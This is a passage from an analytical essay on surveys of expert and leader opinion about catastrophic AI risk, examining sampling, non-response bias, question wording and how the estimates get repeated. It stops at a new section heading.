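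Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) drew up the initial list of 58 invitees for a 2019 leaders' meeting. A critic complained that about half of the respondents to the meeting's survey were in London and that groups working on global poverty were mostly missing. CEA replied that it had invited people from three of the seven organisations the critic had named, so some of the imbalance arose because invitees did not attend or did not fill in the survey. CEA's executive director also accepted that the attendees were better described as people whom CEA staff thought it useful to bring together than as a definitive list of leaders.

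*New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* defends the leaders' survey by comparing it with one that about 2,500 community members answered. The leaders' priorities matched those of the most engaged half of the community fairly well. This suggests that the choice of whom to invite didn't skew the results much, but it can't rule out a bias that both groups share, because people who disagree with a movement's priorities are less likely to become deeply engaged in it.

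Other organisers rely less on personal acquaintance. For *Expert Survey*, which covers technical research priorities, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) started with each key paper's first author in 105 research areas and eventually invited 515 people. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put the same questions to a panel of 14 alignment researchers and to anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum who wanted to vote. They plan to compare the two sets of answers, which should show how much the choice of panel matters, though the forum's voters are self-selected too.

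### Replying, and replying to every question

People who reject the premise of a survey may refuse to answer it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a conference speaker who replied to a survey invitation, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Few AI safety researchers would dismiss the subject, so it is harder to guess which way non-response biases the results of surveying them. Those who think catastrophe is close might not spare the time, and those who think it unlikely might be less interested in the question.

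Response rates vary widely. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies building very advanced AI should do, and 51 (55%) replied. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people to take their survey, and 53 (about 10%) replied.

Respondents can also skip questions. Only 14 of the 19 people in CEA's survey answered the question of whether effective altruism improves safety work. In 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers how likely various AI catastrophes were, but told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This excludes careless guesses, but each scenario's estimate then comes only from people who had found it worth an hour of thought.

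Comments are optional too. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who ran a survey in 2021, noticed that people with high risk estimates left many more substantive comments than the others. He did not know why. Someone who read only the comments would therefore think respondents were more pessimistic than they were.

### Agreeing to publication

Some surveys let each respondent decide whether the organisers may publish their answers. In others, the organisers restrict access to the results as a whole. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published an abbreviated version of their results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and asked anyone who wanted the full version to explain why it would be useful.

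*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to run. It went to 229 people knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. At first, readers had to request access to the results. MichaelA approved every request, usually within a day, and by July 2023 had opened the folder to anyone with the link. He said his view of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had reached its limit on individual users. Readers must still follow a policy on sharing the contents, which probably makes the results less likely to appear in other people's models.

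### The 2020 survey

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their questions to 135 researchers, most of them at twelve organisations working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The published version focuses on how a catastrophe would happen if AI caused one. The five named scenarios, which ranged from a single hostile superintelligence to war and deliberate misuse, had median probabilities of 10% to 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%.

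Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The median respondent gave these three a combined probability of 50%. By that estimate, a programme that completely solved this problem would remove only about half of the risk from AI, so a modeller who multiplies the programme's effect by the whole risk will overestimate the reduction by a factor of about two. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, though, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

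The abbreviated version omits the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, the figure most modellers would want. One of the organisers gave it in a forum comment while discussing Bensinger's survey. The mean was 23% and the median 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

### Bensinger's survey and the forecasts

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He directly contacted MIRI's researchers and some people who had recently left OpenAI. He reached people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley through representatives. The count is approximate, partly because someone at OpenAI posted the survey in a channel with 85 members and asked only those who fitted the description to reply.

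Forty-four people responded, a response rate of 38%. They first estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. They then estimated how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and these estimates differed greatly by organisation.

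| Affiliation given | Respondents | Mean, second question | Median, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

The third row covers people who skipped the optional question about their affiliation. They gave higher estimates than people who named an organisation other than MIRI, perhaps because some of them worked at MIRI. Excluding them would therefore lower the mean. Nobody named DeepMind as their affiliation, although its staff were among the intended recipients.

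In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% probability on a claim close to the first question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%. He thought views had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his prediction.

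Other people underestimated the answers. Bensinger published his questions before the results and invited forecasts. Four of the five forecasts of the mean answer to the first question were too low, ranging from 14% to 23%. MichaelA, who kept a database of published risk estimates, predicted a mean of 40% for MIRI staff and 7% for everyone else. The actual means were 70% for MIRI staff and 19% for those at other named organisations.

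MichaelA was surprised that the survey's results were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates in his database. Bensinger suspected that optimists had been more willing to publish their figures, because people who announce a large risk sound like crackpots, while those who announce a small but worrying one sound like sober scientists. Another commenter had noticed that they tended to give lower estimates when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. MichaelA replied that reluctance to state high estimates publicly could not be the whole explanation, since three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, had also produced lower figures.

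The mix of respondents explains part of the gap between the 2020 and 2021 surveys. Among people who gave an affiliation, 19% worked at MIRI in Bensinger's 2021 survey, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. Reducing MIRI's share of this group to 2% in Bensinger's data lowers the mean answer to the second question from about 37% to 29%. The overall means were 40% in 2021 and 23% in 2020, so this adjustment accounts for roughly half of the difference.

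Questionnaire design may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while the 2020 survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which he thought made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys also defined the catastrophe differently. Bensinger acknowledged that his survey might have pushed answers upwards, since respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he believed the risk was high.

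### What can 44 replies establish about 117 people?

The *no-assumption bound* is the range of results that remain possible if non-respondents could have given any answer at all. Let r be the response rate. At least half of the respondents gave an answer at or below their own median, and those people make up r/2 of everyone invited. If every non-respondent would have given a higher answer, the respondents' median is at the following percentile of the invited group:

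lowest percentile = r ÷ 2

If every non-respondent would have given a lower answer, the non-respondents' share, 1 − r, is added below the median:

highest percentile = r ÷ 2 + (1 − r) = 1 − r ÷ 2

For Bensinger's survey, r is 44/117, so the respondents' median could lie anywhere from about the 19th to the 81st percentile of the answers all invitees would have given. Half of the respondents answered 20% or lower to his first question, but the share of all invitees who would have done so could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths.

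The same reasoning gives bounds for the mean. The mean for the first question would fall from 30% to 11% if all 73 non-respondents had answered 0%, and rise to 74% if they had all answered 100%. The median of the invited group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the non-respondents outnumber the respondents.

The median becomes easier to bound once more than half of the invitees reply. In the 2020 survey, 75 of 135 people replied. If every respondent answered the question, the median of the invited group must lie between about the 10th and 90th percentiles of the answers, which is still a wide range.

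| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Possible percentile of the respondents' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% | 28th to 72nd |
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% | 19th to 81st |
| MichaelA and MaxRa, 2022 | 229 | 107 | 47% | 23rd to 77th |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% | 28th to 72nd |
| CEA's AI safety experts, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% | 18th to 82nd |
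| Meta Coordination Forum, 2023 | 45 | 41 | 91% | 46th to 54th |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | 515 | 53 | 10% | 5th to 95th |

The extremes are unlikely because they would require all 73 of Bensinger's non-respondents to fall on the same side of the respondents' median. He found only a small imbalance between organisations, with MIRI supplying about 15% of the invitees and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation. Reducing MIRI's weight to 15% lowers those respondents' mean answer to the second question by about two percentage points. This adjustment would not correct for any tendency for the more worried people within each organisation to reply more often.

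The bounds apply only to people who were invited. The Meta Coordination Forum has the narrowest range in the table, but its 45 invitees may be the least representative of people who think about AI risk.

### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The most recent large set of answers from leaders in the field dates from February 2026. The organisers of CEA's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on reducing existential risks, surveyed attendees beforehand and published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

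The question did not mention AI, so a modeller who uses 25% as the risk from AI is also counting pandemics, nuclear war and anything else the respondents had in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore a poor input for a model that counts only the deaths a programme prevents.

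The organisers did not report how many people attended, how many answered or how many refused to have their answers published. They acknowledged that publishing only the answers of those who consented adds to the bias from the choice of attendees. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* reported about 160 attendees that year. If the 2026 event was the same size, the 59 published answers cover 37% of attendees, and their median could lie anywhere from the 18th to the 82nd percentile of the whole group.

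For the 2023 event, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the invitees, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. CEA said it wanted a mix of people who would benefit from meeting one another, rather than the people doing the most valuable work. This is a sensible way to plan a conference, but it makes the invitees a poor sampling frame for a survey of expert opinion.

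A commenter called Jan objected to the 2026 results on these grounds. He argued that the organisers invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a few closely connected offices and organisations, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. He said attendees then received memos by prominent members of that group, some of which argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. According to Jan, the organisers then polled the attendees and presented the result as what leaders and key thinkers believed.

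One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected for its outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before, and many probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda. The organiser did not have complete data on this, but comparing when people read the memos with when they submitted their answers might settle it.

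Another commenter thought the reply missed part of Jan's point, because several groups worry about existential risk without sharing that outlook, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. They suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each group, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups on the commenter's list were decently represented.

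The Harvard survey gives some evidence about the memos. After hearing Soares, the audience raised its average risk estimate by 6 percentage points, but the effect depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity before the talk | Respondents | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
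| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Summit attendees presumably resemble the last two groups, so a few memos probably did little to change their risk estimates. The last row covers only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Jan's complaint was also mainly about priorities. The share of the Harvard audience who strongly agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but Kestin and Soares did not break this down by familiarity, so the memos may still have affected what attendees wanted to fund.

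### Surveys on which work deserves money

The summit survey also asked whether people trying to reduce existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various problems. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), human takeovers using AI scored +0.78, and takeovers by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

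Respondents could also choose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, or about nine of the 58 who answered, which placed it tenth out of 14. If everyone had used all three choices, the average field would have been chosen by 21%, so 15% is low, but it doesn't show that respondents rejected the field. Public estimates barely cover the most popular choices, which were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

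These answers concern changes from current spending and are not risk-reduction estimates, so a field can be extremely valuable and still score below zero if it already receives a lot of money. Jan pointed out that the question was also ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more money for one problem means less for another, while others may have voted for everything to grow, so the −0.14 could combine answers to two different questions.

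MichaelA and MaxRa came closer to asking about particular investments. Their respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. A funder still couldn't work out the benefit per dollar from these answers, because a respondent can strongly favour a goal without estimating how much risk it removes.

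### Do respondents favour their own kind of work?

A technical researcher who rates technical research highly may be biased, or may have gone into it for good reasons. The summit's organisers did not publish the answers by type of work, so readers cannot tell whether technical researchers answered differently from other respondents.

CEA's 2023 survey asked which kinds of people AI safety most needed more of. Respondents who worked on governance were most excited about information security experts, followed by current policymakers, with policy students and machine learning doctoral students joint third. Technical respondents ranked the doctoral students joint first with the security experts, and policymakers joint third. Each group slightly favored people like its own members, but the two agreed on most of the list. Each group had only 11 people, and three people belonged to both, so the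 differences could be due to chance.

O'Brien and colleagues had respondents rate only the research areas they knew well, because few people can judge all 105. An area's importance score therefore depends mostly on people who chose to work in or near it. The top-ranked area, how abilities emerge as AI models grow, had a perfect 5 for importance from only three people. Oversight of AI agents ranked fourth, but its importance score of 4.67 is rather more trustworthy because it came from nine ratings.

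Of 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues regard as a strong signal for funders. But respondents assessed about five areas each on average. If each area had an even chance of being rated both important and tractable, and the ratings were independent, someone who assessed five areas would have a 97% chance of giving at least one that rating. So the result is compatible with respondents thinking that half the areas they knew were poor investments.

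Respondents to the 2020 survey estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe if AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with effective altruism and two related movements. In effect, they were estimating the value of their own community's work. The mean was 32%, compared with 23% in the world they expected. On average, then, they credited this work with reducing the risk by nine percentage points, or more than a quarter. The first filter makes this figure hard to use, because researchers who think such work is futile are more likely to have left the field or never joined it.

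Leaders do not always ask for more of the work they do. The people at the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum mostly worked on building and coordinating the effective altruism movement. On average, they wanted 23% of the movement's resources to go to building communities and fields, and 68% to direct work on problems. A few suggested capping community and field building at about 25%. Without knowing its current share, we can't tell whether 23% would be an increase or a cut.

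Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, asked 25 forum attendees about the funding needs of the movement's core organisations and the skills those organisations should hire for. They also sent a shorter version to other organisations to get a broader view of hiring needs, but only seven people replied.

Respondents may also echo someone else's priorities. At the 2023 forum, they rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), and the average was 4.4. If many leaders partly follow the same funder, their 41 answers provide less evidence than 41 independent answers would, and that funder would learn less from their agreement than it might think.

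## How much non-response shifts survey results

Surveys of AI safety researchers are small, and their organisers can rarely tell how non-respondents would have answered. There is better evidence from the wider AI research field, where AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has spent years trying to measure the problem. It has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016 with almost identical questions. The newest published wave is from 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The detailed checks for non-response bias, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, concern the 2023 wave, which received 2,778 replies and produced median risk estimates of 5% or 10%.

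For that wave, AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses belonging to authors who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. 
Excluding the 1,607 emails that failed, 2,778 of 18,459 people (15%) answered at least one question. At that rate, the no-assumption bound is almost useless, because the respondents' median could lie anywhere from about the 8th to the 92nd percentile of all invitees' answers. A narrower range requires evidence about who replied.

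### How strong would the bias have to be?

Suppose 40 of every 100 respondents are concerned about a catastrophe, and concerned people reply twice as often as others. Each concerned respondent then represents half as many invitees as each unconcerned one, so the 40 count as 20, against 60. The true share is 20/80, or 25%. If concerned people reply 1.5 times as often, the true share is about 31%. In general, if s is the share among respondents and k is how many times as often concerned people reply,

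true share = (s ÷ k) ÷ (s ÷ k + 1 − s)

The 40% figure is realistic, because between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Modellers usually need a probability, not a share of concerned people. One version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Suppose people who would answer above that median reply k times as often as people who would answer below it. The median for all invitees is then the answer at this percentile of the replies:

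percentile = 25 + 25 ÷ k

The lower half of the answers must average between 0% and 5%, so the upper half must average between 27.4% and 32.4%. Giving the upper half less weight produces the ranges below for the mean.

| Concerned people reply | A 40% share becomes | A mean of 16.2% becomes | The true median is at the respondents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 40% | 16.2% | 50th percentile |
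| 1.25 times as often | 35% | 14% to 15% | 45th percentile |
| 1.5 times as often | 31% | 13% to 14% | 42nd percentile |
| Twice as often | 25% | 11% to 12% | 38th percentile |
| Three times as often | 18% | 8% to 11% | 33rd percentile |

According to AI Impacts, the answer at the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median, so the median would not change if the more worried half had replied 1.25 times as often as the other half. At higher ratios the median might fall, depending on how many people answered exactly 5%. The mean would stay above 8% even if the more worried half had replied three times as often.

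Non-response can overturn claims about majorities much more easily. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If the share was 55%, people who held that view would only need to reply slightly more than 1.22 times as often as everyone else for the true figure to be below half.

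### The organisers' tests

Grace's main precaution was a vague invitation, which described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The wording matters because most non-respondents never saw a question. About 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which implies roughly 490 such people in 2023, compared with about 15,200 who never looked. The 490 could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If opinions about extinction had a large effect on who replied, it must have been mostly through how people reacted to the email.

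Some recipients could have guessed the subject by recognising Grace's name or following links to earlier surveys. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, since she also changed other parts of the email. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, because a MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off a similar number of sceptics. The 2016 wave is more reassuring, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%.

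AI Impacts also paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each. Payment gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part, so opinions should have less effect on who responds. It may introduce a different bias, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at a large company. Grace suggests paying some people far more than $50 and seeing whether the answers change, which would be a good way to find out how much interest in the subject still matters.

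The evidence on drop-out is the most conclusive. About 95% of people who answered one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A particular extinction question can have few answers because the organisers randomly gave different people different versions. Grace calculated a worst case, in which the least worried 5% had left early and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the value is still 5%.

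Grace also takes the low drop-out rate as a sign that few people refused the survey because they expected such questions. That inference is weaker, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for finishing it has good reasons to continue that don't apply to someone deciding whether to open an email.

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts looked up demographic details of many non-respondents. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up about a tenth of the people invited, so if their mean risk estimate was ten percentage points below men's, weighting them properly would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate and gave higher risk estimates. If they were 40% of invitees and their mean was five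 points higher than other invitees', weighting them properly would raise the overall mean by about a third of a point, cancelling out the correction for women.

Those gaps in opinion are invented, but even gaps several times larger would make little difference. A more serious limitation is that the comparison can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply. Reweighting Bensinger's survey by organisation has the same limitation.

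Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little" (it had come up in a few conversations at most), the median risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have replied out of concern about AI risk. Another 10.3% said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. Nearly all AI safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they can't be much more than a tenth of the sample. Even if everyone in that 10.3% gave a high estimate, excluding them would again move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers.

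This makes it very unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% figure. A milder bias among everyone else is still possible, since a researcher who finds all speculation about the future of AI tiresome may delete the email without having a developed view of the risk. The test also doesn't show that 5% is right. Answers from people who can't remember thinking about the question are good evidence of what researchers would say if asked, but rather poor evidence of how large the risk is.

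In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help people who advocate slowing AI down. Grace thinks such motives could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were 10% and all of these people would have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median for all invitees would be the 45th percentile of the replies, which is still 5%. However, twelve people are too few to support a precise figure, and some who said they lacked time might have made time if they had taken the danger seriously.

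### What the critics object to

When Grace posted a summary of the 2023 results (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024), a reader called lilly replied that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently if they had. The vague invitation partly addresses this objection, and the results from low-interest respondents address it better.

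Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported other researchers' complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work.

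Of the three, only Dietterich fits the bias that lilly described, and only if he estimates the risk as low. Van Erven's answers are presumably in the data. Mitchell's reason would apply to a survey on any subject. However, she suspected that people with fewer emails or a stronger wish to be heard were more likely to reply, and that these people tended to be junior. This could distort the results if junior researchers are more or less worried than senior ones.

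Several of the critics' objections would still apply if everyone had replied. Dietterich pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Van Erven thought it pointless to ask about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Mitchell objected to the sampling frame, which left out two leading conferences on AI ethics. Their participants might well give different answers, and weighting the replies of people from other conferences can't correct for their absence.

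Grace answered that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of other concerns. She has since argued that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses disprove this. She doesn't defend the guesses as forecasts. Respondents' predictions vary so widely, and change so much with the wording of the question, that most must be fairly inaccurate.

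Some critics also distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which have supported work on existential risk. Grace replied that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She added that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then put the bias back to satisfy funders. Her reply is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion but is less convincing about framing, since people who already think extinction is an important question will tend to ask about it, whoever funds them.

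Question format could matter far more than non-response. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and being told to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that respondents who write 5% mean something tiny, because they could have written 0% or 1%. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, and she knows of no other experiment that has found such an effect. If other researchers confirm it, the effect would be much larger than every correction in the table above.

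### Surveys with other designs

Three other surveys asked experts about AI risk in different ways. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey from the summer of 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field ran. The most recent data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that answers new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

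| Survey | Who took part | Response rate | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 15% | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly authors at one large machine learning conference | 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated |
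| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4% to 8% | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Recruited panel of experts | Standing panel | Chance that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only the first and last rows contain probabilities, and those refer to different events. The panel's definition includes a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity, which AI Impacts would not necessarily count, and excludes a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, which AI Impacts would count.

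Field did less than Grace to hide the survey's subject. In his consent form, he told people that he would test their familiarity with AI safety concepts and ask them to read a short text, such as one describing a threat from AI. About a fifth of his respondents dropped out before the final third of the survey, compared with about 5% over the whole of Grace's. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, but many sceptics did take part, as the 43% shows.

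His results by familiarity give a rough idea of what such a bias would do. Among people who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Oversampling people who know the safety literature would therefore make researchers look more worried. But familiarity was a weak predictor of general concern. Familiarity with another safety concept, "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation), had a correlation of −0.23 with calling catastrophic risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. AI safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and removing them raises average agreement that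 the risks are overstated from 3.13 to about 3.29 on a five-point scale.

The UCL team invited 99,516 people and paid none of them. AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for this survey, but the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only the 4,260 responses that the UCL team analysed. Counting everyone who started, as O'Donovan and colleagues do, gives 7.6% for UCL. Counting only those who finished gives about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. On these comparisons, the AI Impacts response rate was still two to three times UCL's, rather than nearly four times.

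The UCL team takes the 3% as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. The figure is compatible with a 5% median, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, or even 20%, and still worry most about misinformation, which they may consider certain. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A funder can use the UCL result to learn researchers' priorities, but a modeller can't use it as a probability of catastrophe.

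The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the same survey, notes that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%, since the team could put one answer in several categories and not everyone in them was thinking of a catastrophe.

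O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. This is a reasonable complaint about quoting a median alone, but their own question also leaves out how likely or severe each person thinks their worry is, and it records only one worry per person.

The panel reduces one kind of non-response, because people join before they know the questions in each wave. A sceptic who has agreed to forecast robotics and economic growth will probably also answer an occasional question about catastrophe. Selection still affects who joins. The organisers describe the members as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters, and few people want to make forecasts every month.

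The experts' 2% and 10% assume different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Someone who agreed with both medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. That is close to the 5% from Grace's survey, but partly by luck, since the two figures cover different events and dates. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, so the definition of harm can change the estimate far more than the choice of experts.

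### From 5% among researchers to 25% among safety leaders

The leaders who answered the 2026 Summit on Existential Security survey gave a median of 25%, five times the usual figure from the wider field. Part of the gap exists because the summit's figure covers every cause of catastrophe, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. In the ninth wave of the panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Applying those shares to the summit's 25% would leave about 17% or 8% for AI. The leaders probably attribute a larger share to AI than the panel's experts did, because a pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to end the species.

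The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved greatly in between. Nobody has asked the wider field the summit's question in 2026, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to timing.

Non-response in the researcher survey could explain the gap only if worried researchers were less likely to reply. Grace's critics suspect they were more likely to reply, and if so, the true gap is wider than it looks. On one version of the question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. For the true median to reach 10%, people with lower estimates would have to have replied about 1.6 times as often as the others. The low response rate among people who studied in Asia creates a small bias in that direction, but not nearly a large enough one.

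Non-response among the leaders could explain more. The summit published answers from 59 people, none below 5%. If about 160 people attended, as in 2023, the median for all attendees could be as low as 5% only if roughly 80 of the other 101 put the risk at 5% or less. That seems very unlikely among people who chose to attend a meeting about existential risk. A median of 20% or even 15% is easier to imagine, so non-response could plausibly explain a few points of the 20-point gap between the surveys, and perhaps as many as ten.

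The size of the gap also depends on which average is used. The mean was 34% at the summit and 16.2% in Grace's survey, so the leaders' estimate is about twice as high by the mean and five times as high by the median. Evidently many ordinary AI researchers, though a minority in their field, hold views that would not stand out at the summit.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who enters AI safety and who gets invited to its meetings. The Harvard audience's estimates of around 50% before the talk suggest how far self-selection can move the answer. Thinking about the subject seems to matter less, at least in Grace's survey, where people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Full-time work on AI safety may teach people more, though. A modeller who uses 25% instead of 5% is therefore mostly deciding whose judgement to trust, and a perfect response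 rate in both surveys would not settle that.

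## Which numbers get repeated and what is lost on the way

Many people first see a risk estimate in an article, talk or forum comment, after someone else has chosen to repeat it and decided how much of the original to keep. This selection can be strong. In the case of the antidepressant trials, other researchers cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones. There seems to be no comparable count for AI risk estimates, so we don't know how much more often writers repeat a single figure than a range, or a striking figure than a dull one.

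The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, such as AI Safety Camp quoting only the middle of a tenfold range, or Mox reducing a disputed ranking to 120 viewer minutes per dollar. People know about these cases because somebody complained, so the cases can show how information gets lost but not how often.

Caveats could disappear quickly as an estimate is repeated. If each writer keeps a caveat 70% of the time and copies from the previous writer instead of the source, only about a third of third-hand versions will still have it. A correction is even less likely to be passed on, because it appears after some of the copying has already happened.

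### Eight lives per dollar

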